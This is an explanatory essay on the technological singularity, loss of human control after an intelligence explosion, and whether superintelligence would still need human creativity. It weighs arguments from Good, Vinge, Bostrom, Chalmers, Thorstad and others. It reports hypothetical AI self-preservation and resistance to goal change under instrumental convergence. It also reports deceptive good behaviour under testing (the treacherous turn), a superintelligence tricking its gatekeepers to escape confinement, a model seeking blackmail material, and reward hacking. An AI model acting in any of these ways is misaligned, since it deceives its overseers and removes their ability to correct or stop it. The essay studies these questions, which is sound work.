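# Losing control of AI after a technological singularity, and whether superintelligence would still need human creativity

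## What the two claims say

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or steer. In most accounts, the cause is artificial intelligence. Once AI systems can design better AI systems, each generation could produce the next one faster, and machine intelligence could rise far above the human level in a short time. Writers call this rapid rise an intelligence explosion and the process behind it recursive self-improvement.

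The first claim is that an intelligence explosion could put AI beyond human control. The second is that a collective superintelligence, one that arises from many cooperating minds, would still depend on human minds to explore new ideas. Some people take the second claim as a reason to expect that humans would be kept around or retain some influence. The literature on the first claim goes back about sixty years. No single text sets out the second, so a reader has to assemble it from several authors who each argued for only part of it.

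### Where the word comes from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the remark and noted that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

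The British mathematician I. J. Good added the superhuman intellect in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge identified the singularity with the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point where "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in two books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and a sequel in 2024. Based on long-run growth curves, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

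Vinge and Kurzweil use the word "singularity" for different things. Vinge uses it for people's inability to foresee what minds greater than their own will do. Kurzweil uses it for change that accelerates along a curve a forecaster can extend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that the two ideas are hard to reconcile. Someone who extrapolates trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence is predicting what Vinge thought people could not predict.

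Mathematics supplies a stricter meaning, growth that becomes infinite in finite time. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the word this way and illustrates it with an argument that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Now let AI systems do the research, running on the computers that they improve. The next doubling still takes two years of work, but after each doubling the researchers get through two years of work in half the calendar time. The doublings therefore take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to four years:

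2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

At each doubling, *t* years after the start, speed equals 4 / (4 − *t*) times its original value. It is double after two years, fourfold after three and eightfold after three and a half, and at four years the formula has no finite value. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity. Exponential growth has a constant rate and stays finite at any finite time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective computing power for AI (hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency multiplied together) grows about tenfold a year. A decade at that pace would multiply it by ten billion, but the growth would still be exponential and so have no mathematical singularity.

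They add that people now apply the word "singularity" to any rapid take-off, whatever its shape. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it this way in July 2026 when he said "we are now in the singularity" while describing the change as one exponential with no decisive tipping point. He was talking about speed, and his description rules out the mathematical meaning.

Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a strict singularity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before infinity. The claim about control barely depends on a strict singularity, because people could lose control of a process that is merely much faster than they are. Hutter observes that present computers are far from the physical limits, so growth could stop at those limits and still change the world almost beyond recognition.

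### Superintelligence, alone or in company

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. It could run on one computer or on many networked ones. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

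The second claim is compatible with that definition, even though the definition includes scientific creativity. A system can be better than every person at science and still gain from what people add, as a strong mathematician may gain from a weaker colleague who has been looking at other problems. Whether the gain would be more than trivial is an empirical question.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Vinge had drawn much the same contrast, doubting that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. A group of smaller intellects counts as a collective superintelligence if its joint performance,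 across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains that a collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and that it does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel.

Bostrom suggested that a loosely integrated collective might fail at problems whose solutions have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be verified separately. He included some artistic creation and perhaps some scientific breakthroughs among these problems. He thought they might need concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans, and his candidate for solving them was a quality superintelligence, which a capable collective might later build. The passage therefore does not seem to support the second claim, although it links a collective's weakness to creative work.

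It matters whether the collective consists only of machines or also includes people. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to be a collective of millions of running copies. To qualify, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Vinge thought that large computer networks "and their associated users" might wake up as a superhuman entity, and that the Internet of 1993, with its millions of human participants, might be an early form.

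Any collective that includes people trivially depends on them, so the second claim has content only if it is about what would happen if the people left. Genewein and colleagues describe a definition of superintelligence, which they call "human obsolescence", that a system meets when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. The second claim is then the prediction that machines working with people would stay clearly ahead of machines alone in the search for new ideas.

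Hutter expected any such lead to be temporary because the capacity of a human brain is bounded. In a person joined to a computer, only the artificial part can keep growing, so the biological part eventually becomes superfluous. Genewein and colleagues chose not to adopt the obsolescence definition, partly because it makes it easy to overlook that people would still be needed to use the system for results that people find worthwhile, even if they could add no cognitive work.

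### What control can mean

Control in the narrowest sense means that the operators of a particular system can stop it, correct it or give it a different task. In a broader sense, it means deciding how fast the technology develops and in what direction. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that societies have made significant efforts to control the trajectory of nuclear power, cars and plastics, usually only after some damage was done. In the broadest sense, control is the power to decide where society goes. Müller also records the fear of losing control in this sense, that AI may "end the era of human control on planet Earth".

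People can have one of these kinds of control without the others. Imagine a country where hospitals, banks and ministries all run on AI systems, and officials can shut down any one of them. Foreign competitors release stronger systems every few months, and nobody in the country can slow that development because the developers are elsewhere. Parliament still votes, but on plans that its members cannot follow and dare not reject, since services would collapse without the AI systems that drew them up. The operators control each system, but the citizens have lost control of both the technology and their common future. Conversely, a treaty might halt all further development a week after operators had lost control of one existing system.

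Vinge gave two separate arguments that people would lose control. He doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman mind, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to devise advice that would incidentally free it. He also doubted that governments could stop the research, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage and a ban would only ensure that someone else gets it first. A reliable method of confinement would answer the first argument but not the second.

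### What counts as creative

An idea is creative if it is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of letters is almost certainly new, and competently repeating a valuable idea is not creative either. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), added that a creative idea is surprising, and she distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. The second claim is mainly about historical novelty. A machine that rediscovers a known theorem has done something impressive but has not added to the stock of human ideas.

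Boden also described three ways of arriving at such ideas:

- **Combining** familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Picturing the heart as a pump joins anatomy to plumbing.
- **Exploring** a known space of possibilities, whose rules stay fixed. A composer who writes a new fugue within the conventions of counterpoint works like this, and so does a chess player who finds a new move in an old opening.
- **Changing the space**, by altering or dropping one of its rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Mathematicians who gave up Euclid's postulate about parallel lines obtained geometries in which the angles of a triangle no longer add up to 180 degrees.

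Boden uses "exploration" to mean a search within known rules. In the second claim, "creative exploration" has a broader meaning, the search for new and valuable ideas where nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like. Chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous result, so a machine can try millions of moves and learn which ones win. Whoever first dropped the parallel postulate had no such result to learn from. The claim that superintelligence would still depend on people is easiest to defend in cases like that and hardest to defend where a program can check the answer.

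People might also be necessary for either half of creativity. They might supply the novelty, because their lives and interests lead them to ideas that machines would not generate. Or machines might generate the ideas and rely on people to recognise which ones are worth having. The remark by Genewein and colleagues about results that people find worthwhile supports only the second role, because machines could need people to judge ideas without needing them to come up with any.

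### How the claims fit together

The two claims are logically independent, though they seem opposed because one is grim and the other consoling. Both could be true, both could be false, or either could be true without the other.

| | People lose control | People keep control |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines still need human ideas** | Machines maintain a human population for its ideas and decide everything else themselves. | People and machines do research together, and people set the aims and can stop the work. |
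| **Machines do not need human ideas** | Machines do all the research and direct society, and people live with the results or do not survive them. | Machines do all the research at people's request and remain open to correction. |

Good's best-known sentence covers both cases in the bottom row. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People become unnecessary as inventors either way, but they remain in charge only if the proviso holds. Hutter describes an extreme loss of control, in which an expanding computer world competes with the remaining humans for matter and soon overtakes any who try to flee.

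The top right-hand cell resembles what Vinge called intelligence amplification. He proposed human-computer teams for art, chess and hard search problems, in which the user would guide the program as much as the program informed the user. The top left-hand cell is less familiar but matters most to anyone who draws comfort from the second claim. A superintelligence could need people and look after them, as a beekeeper does with bees, without consulting them about its decisions.

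An argument from "machines would need human ideas" to "people would keep a say" also needs a premise about power, for example that people could withhold their ideas and that the machines could not get them by force, copying or deception. The weaker conclusion that people would be kept alive requires only that the machines keep needing human ideas and that meeting this need takes more than a token number of living people.

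## The case that an intelligence explosion would end human control

The argument that people would lose control exists in many versions, most of which share six premises:

1. AI systems will become as good as people at AI research.
2. They will then design successors better than themselves.
3. The improvements will compound into a rapid rise in machine intelligence.
4. The resulting systems will outthink people wherever the two come into conflict.
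5. The goals of those systems need not be ours.
6. People will be unable to correct or stop them.

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, although people could still lose control in another way, for instance if institutions gradually stopped needing them. Most of the premises are empirical claims about what machines will be able to do, how quickly they will become able to do it, and how people could respond. The premise about goals is partly philosophical, because it depends on whether a highly intelligent system could have any goal whatsoever. It also depends on the empirical question of which goals the systems that companies build will actually have.

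### From AI research to superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought his theory of the brain would explain only part of its behaviour. Machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what design principles they would use.

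In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He distinguishes three levels: AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for disasters, a lack of motivation to go on, or active prevention.

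One of Chalmers's arguments that there will be AI starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. He argues that people will eventually be able to simulate this machine closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and that a system that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle object that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers replies that his argument defines intelligence by behaviour alone, and that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Anyone who believes that the brain relies on non-mechanical processes can still reject the argument. But humans could lose control even without AI that does everything the brain does, since a system could be excellent at AI research and poor at much else.

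Compounding comes in between AI+ and AI++. As the philosopher Prinz (2013) restates the reasoning, intelligence of any degree *n* should eventually lead to intelligence of degree *n* + 1, and enough such steps lead to AI++. Repetition alone does not guarantee this, because the steps could shrink. Suppose that each generation is 20% more capable than the one before. After 25 generations, capability has risen about 95-fold. Now suppose that the first gain is 20% but each later gain is half the previous one: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. An endless series of improvements then adds less than 50% in total:

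1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.46

Every generation still improves on the last, but no explosion follows. Hutter reports that Chalmers himself discusses obstacles including diminishing returns, an upper limit on intelligence, and local maxima, which are designs that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist. Researchers have tried to find out which of the two series AI research resembles by measuring its returns. Both series also rely on the assumption that capability lies on a single scale. Chalmers makes the same simplifying assumption, and he acknowledges that someone might deny that "intelligence" names one measurable property.

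### Why speed matters in itself

Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, because he wanted a conclusion that was hard to dispute. In his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) again spoke of superintelligence "within centuries". A rise that takes decades gives governments time to study it, pass laws and repair their mistakes. The claim that people would lose control therefore depends on a faster explosion than the one Chalmers defends, or on some other reason why people would fail to use the time.

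If AI systems completed a year's worth of research every week, a government laboratory that needed three months to test a new model would report its findings after the technology had advanced by thirteen years' worth of research. This would be like publishing a safety report on the systems of 2013 in 2026. A law that took a year to draft and pass would be 52 years of research behind. Oversight could fall this far behind even if nobody was careless and the AI systems were not hostile.

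Correcting a technology also tends to take several rounds. In each one, people notice a harm, argue about its cause, agree on a remedy and find out whether it works, all at human speed however fast the machines run. Institutions can prepare automatic responses, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a sudden fall in prices, but only for kinds of failure that someone has foreseen. Vinge thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

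Hutter describes how an intelligence explosion would look to people outside it. For a while they could record what the machines were doing and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. The machines might pass them information as fast as a human brain can digest it. Eventually people could measure only coarse statistics, much as a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. If the machines only used a fixed amount of matter more and more efficiently, people might come to no harm, but they could neither understand nor direct the process.

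Machines would have advantages besides speed. The physicist Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that they could hold enormous amounts of information in mind at once and form groups much larger and more effective than any group of people. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that more reasoning would bring anything close to omniscience. He argues that extra computation helps greatly with chess or theorem proving but much less with markets and societies, where the information needed for accurate prediction is often unavailable. No system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when. This limits what a superintelligence could foresee, but people face the same uncertainty, and a system only has to predict and plan better than its opponents to win a conflict.

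### Whether intelligence brings good goals

A system that outthinks people is no threat to human control if it pursues what they want, including their wish to stay in charge. The argument therefore depends on a reason to expect the system to have other goals. A goal here means an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings or conscious wishes.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom makes a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable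 to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could still pursue a goal as pointless as counting sand. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. His preference may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly to satisfy it. Bostrom adds that even if there are objective moral truths, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a system could plan superbly without being able to understand them.

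The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom describes ways a superintelligence's goals could be predictable. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goal they intended, or it might inherit human motives if they built it by copying a human brain. Showing that its goals are likely to differ from ours requires evidence about how developers build AI.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares try to explain why an AI's goals might differ from what its developers wanted. They point out that developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour there. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness when sweet food provided energy. People later invented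 sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. In the same way, a trained system might come to pursue something that accompanied success in training but has little to do with its developers' aims.

### Why different goals favour the same means

Bostrom expects people and machines with different goals to come into conflict rather than go their own ways, because some means are useful for almost any goal and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

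A system meant to eradicate malaria and a system that calculates digits of pi would both achieve more if they kept running, and both could use more computers and electricity. Both would also have a reason to resist a change of goal. If somebody reassigned the malaria system to traffic planning, more people would die of malaria, which is a bad outcome by the standard of its present goal. This reasoning doesn't assume that the systems fear death or lust for power. Bostrom therefore dislikes the term "drives", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for the same tendencies. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so serves many different goals.

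For software, keeping the same goal may matter more than keeping the same hardware. A program can move to another computer or make an exact copy of itself, and a copy with the same goal will carry on the work, so switching off one machine might achieve very little.

Bostrom states the thesis cautiously and lists situations in which an agent would change its own final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a bargain. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. An agent could presumably also have the final goal of remaining open to correction, which would give it a reason to accept changes that could outweigh its reasons to resist them. So the thesis gives a reason to expect resistance from systems whose goals take no account of human control, but it does not show that people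 cannot build a different kind of system.

### Heylighen's objection to the single fixed goal

People who argue from instrumental convergence usually picture an agent with one final goal that governs everything it does. Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, objected in August 2026 that real intelligence does not work like this.

He argues that animals do not maximise any single quantity. Evolution gave them many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as pain, taste and fear, and people also have social norms. These mechanisms often conflict, which stops any one of them from pushing behaviour to an extreme. Large language models (AI systems that learn to continue human text) learned both their values and their knowledge from that text. If a user asks such a model to maximise paperclip production, it will look for sensible ways to make paperclips and will not suggest using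 human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Natural selection also did not shape the model to compete for resources or rank. Its users supply its goals, and its developers select it for usefulness.

Heylighen also argues that an agent judging every step by its contribution to one distant goal would have too many sequences of steps to compare. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ (roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸) possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more. On his account, agents cope by using many learned values to judge what is relevant, which an agent that cared only about paperclips could not do. If it tried to eliminate every potential obstacle to paperclip production, it would have to deal with rust, termites and meteorites as well as people, and it could never list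 every obstacle.

Chess also suggests a reply, because programs have been able to beat world champions since 1997 without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. They pursue a single goal, winning, and use shortcuts to judge which positions are promising. A system with one distant goal could likewise use learned shortcuts without valuing them for their own sake. It would not have to eliminate every obstacle either, and it could easily notice an obstacle such as a person about to switch it off.

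Having many values does not necessarily make an agent easier to correct. People have many conflicting values, and they still accumulate resources, defend their lives and resist attempts to change their convictions. If a system has ten goals, switching it off would probably set back most of them.

Some of Heylighen's own examples also fit poorly with his confidence. He describes a model that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he trusts that developers can prevent this by training the model to refuse. He accepts that reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to earn its reward without doing the intended task, is a real problem. So he allows that a model might choose harmful means to an innocent end, which is a mild form of the behaviour that Bostrom predicts. He also concedes that AI agents selected for their ability to reproduce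 independently could evolve values that conflict with ours and compete with people for electricity.

The objection does count against the assumption that a superintelligence would single-mindedly pursue one goal by default. A system that has learned from human writing probably starts much closer to human values than a mind chosen at random from all possible minds. Long training for success at difficult tasks, or changes that AI systems make to their successors, could move it away from those values. Experiments are needed to find out how far, because conceptual arguments about agents in general cannot settle the question.

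### Why correction might fail

In 1951 Alan Turing imagined that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He added that even then, people should feel greatly humbled as a species. Later writers doubted that people would remain able to turn the machines off.

Vinge argued that physical confinement would fail because a fast enough mind would talk its way out. He also argued against building rules into the machine, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition among people would then favour the more dangerous models. Bostrom's view of confinement was similar, according to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines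 that won't kill us* (2015). He thought withholding Internet access or robotic arms could be useful in the early stages, but expected that a superintelligence might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that testing might provide no warning. People would modify or shut down a weak system that behaved badly, so a system with its own goals has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it, and only then to act on those goals. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. The possibility makes the sixth premise hard to refute, because a safe system and a deceptive one would both be expected to behave well in a test. For the same reason, good behaviour is not evidence of deception, so anyone who suspects deception needs other evidence.

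Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers usually learn from failures. The first serious failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it, so methods developers had tried only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one.

Aguirre asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. A system can be unpredictable and still be controllable. Few people can predict a good chess program's next move, but anyone can close the program. Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine great intelligence with broad competence and the ability to act independently, a combination that a chess program lacks. He also thinks many of the dangers would remain even if developers could make such systems reliably do what people want, because companies and states would still be racing each other for the power they expected the systems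 to bring.

### A proof about containment

The computer scientists Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues tried to go beyond such doubts in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), with a proof based on the halting problem. In 1936 Turing had shown that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. The new proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that people have a perfect safety test:

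1. Suppose that a test can examine any program with any input and always answer correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, in a way that cannot itself hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if *T* ever stops.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and otherwise it does not. When the safety test examines the new program, its answer therefore also reveals whether *T* stops.
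4. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so the perfect safety test cannot exist.

The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion applies only to a test that works on all possible programs, and nobody needs one. A program that adds two numbers, displays the result and stops is easy to analyse. For more complicated programs, designers could let the test answer "don't know", and operators could refuse to run any program that got that answer. They would reject many harmless programs, but this is consistent with the theorem. Similarly, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever divide by zero, yet programmers can write particular programs and prove that they never will.

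The theorem also doesn't depend on superintelligence; it covers even short, simple programs. Strictly speaking, it applies to ideal computers with unlimited memory. An isolated real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. This is hopeless in practice because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

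Alfonseca and his colleagues showed that people cannot build a superintelligence by whatever means they like and then rely on a universal checker to certify it. Their result does not rule out controlling a particular system, but developers would have to restrict themselves to designs they can check. Those designs might be less capable than the ones they cannot check, so Vinge's point about competition applies here too.

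### Where defenders of the argument see its weaknesses

Several defenders acknowledge ways the argument could fail. Chalmers considers whether the ability to design AI might grow without matching growth in other abilities. A system could then become superb at AI research but remain mediocre at persuasion or military strategy, so an intelligence explosion would not guarantee that it could outthink people in a conflict. Vinge granted that runaway improvement might never begin. If designing better hardware became too complex to automate, he wrote, performance would level off, and people would own some very powerful computers that never "woke up".

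Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and an understanding of AI similar to today's. Their prediction does not cover a project that benefits from a real advance in either. Good, by contrast, thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which suggests that he did not consider loss of control the likely result.

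Hutter agrees with Chalmers that the most likely obstacle to a singularity is people deciding against it, although neither thinks this very likely. Hutter compares the difficulty of resisting technology and market forces with the slow progress of climate negotiations. Aguirre is more hopeful. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, he believes governments could agree to limit computing power and verify compliance. If he is right, people could avoid losing control by not building the systems at all, and Vinge was wrong to think a ban would only ensure that someone else builds them first.

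## The case that people would keep control

Aguirre would keep people in control by preventing anyone from building the most dangerous systems. Other writers expect people to stay in control even if development continues. Some deny that machine intelligence will explode. Others argue that a capable system has only as much power as institutions give it, or that the builders of self-improving AI can decide how closely to supervise it. These arguments are independent, and each faces a different objection.

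### Why progress might slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He rejects the assumption that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, and their argument requires that growth to be sustained.

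Fast growth often doesn't last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites United Nations projections that population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He thinks anyone who predicts sustained hyperbolic growth in machine intelligence needs unusually strong evidence, because there are several reasons to expect a slowdown.

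One argument that people would keep control is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold, and companies kept up the pace by using more labour and capital. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves.

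Bottlenecks are another reason. If AI made nine-tenths of a process infinitely fast and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. For AI research, the slow tenth might be mining materials, building chip factories or generating electricity. Physics also sets limits, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

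Finally, Thorstad doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Thorstad finds little in the work of Chalmers or Bostrom to outweigh these reasons. Chalmers had pointed to Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high over many generations. Bostrom had supposed that capability doubles every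 eighteen months while research effort stays roughly constant, but the effort that went into chips rose enormously.

### How much a limited explosion could change

The history of chips can also support the case against an intelligence explosion. For forty years, ideas became harder to find, and progress continued because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. An explosion would likewise require AI systems to add research effort faster than the problems get harder, and whether they could is an empirical question. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

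Even if Thorstad is right about the slowdown, research could outpace human oversight before it happens. Thorstad himself says diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Nobody knows how far research would have to advance before people could no longer oversee it.

The word "linear" can be misleading here, as chess shows. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A program that gains rating points at a steady pace therefore improves its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially. Such steady gains took chess programs from beginner level past every human player without an intelligence explosion.

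A sceptical essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that runaway self-improvement is a fallacy because virtually all real processes reach an equilibrium. But that equilibrium could lie far above the human level, as Hutter's point about physical limits implies. Similarly, the economist Noah Smith writes in his preface to Naam's essay that he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

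Slower growth would still help people keep control. Thorstad points out that it would give governments time to react. It would also let rival projects catch up, so a single system would be less likely to dominate the world. Anyone who predicts catastrophe without an intelligence explosion must explain how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking or social influence, could permanently disempower humanity. He thinks existing attempts to explain this are not detailed enough.

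Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence also depends on the assumption that rapid growth is very unlikely to begin with, which readers may not share. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain notes that some of the most aggressive predictions from 10 or 15 years ago have come true, although he distrusts anyone who offers a firm timetable.

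In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of the AI company Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Some critics replied that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Even a precise doubling would cover only one period of improvement, so Thorstad could give the same answer he gave to the example of Turing.

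### Whether a mind can improve itself alone

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, raised a different objection to the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and a situation, so a mind can't improve itself in isolation. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says the idea relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a longer interview, gives his alternative view that intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment.

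A child with a remarkable brain who grew up without language, books or other people would not invent calculus, and a better brain would make little difference. If AI depends on outside knowledge in the same way, a program that rewrote its own code in isolation would soon stop improving, because it would have nothing new to learn from.

Chollet's critics replied in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay. One of them addressed the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. The critic objected that this average includes problems from completely random worlds, where intelligence would be useless. A superintelligence would only have to outperform people in the actual world, where people and animals already show that fairly general reasoners can exist.

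The sealed room is also a poor comparison for an AI company, because today's models learn from an enormous body of human writing, run experiments on real computers and talk to many users. Large numbers of copies could share what they discovered, which would give them something like a culture of their own. Surroundings also do not determine how much a mind can achieve, since humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet but only humans built universities.

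Chollet's argument is therefore strongest when applied to a program working alone. More broadly, it implies that AI progress depends on access to the world, some of which people can grant or refuse.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should continue to control. Their use of "normal" allows for large effects, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet, but they think AI's effects will take decades to unfold. They also think that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. As AI advances, they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling it.

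The case depends on a distinction between a system's capability, which is what it can do, and its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A program might be better at trading shares than any fund manager, but it has no effect on the market until someone gives it money, an account and permission to trade. The owner can also limit the size of its trades or close the account. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

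Institutions also tend to be slow to grant permission. Developers can't correct a self-driving car's failures until the car encounters them on real roads, and people may not want to be test subjects. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether such testing limits the speed of development itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Nine years later, *Prospect* reported that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had hired 55% more radiologists since his prediction.

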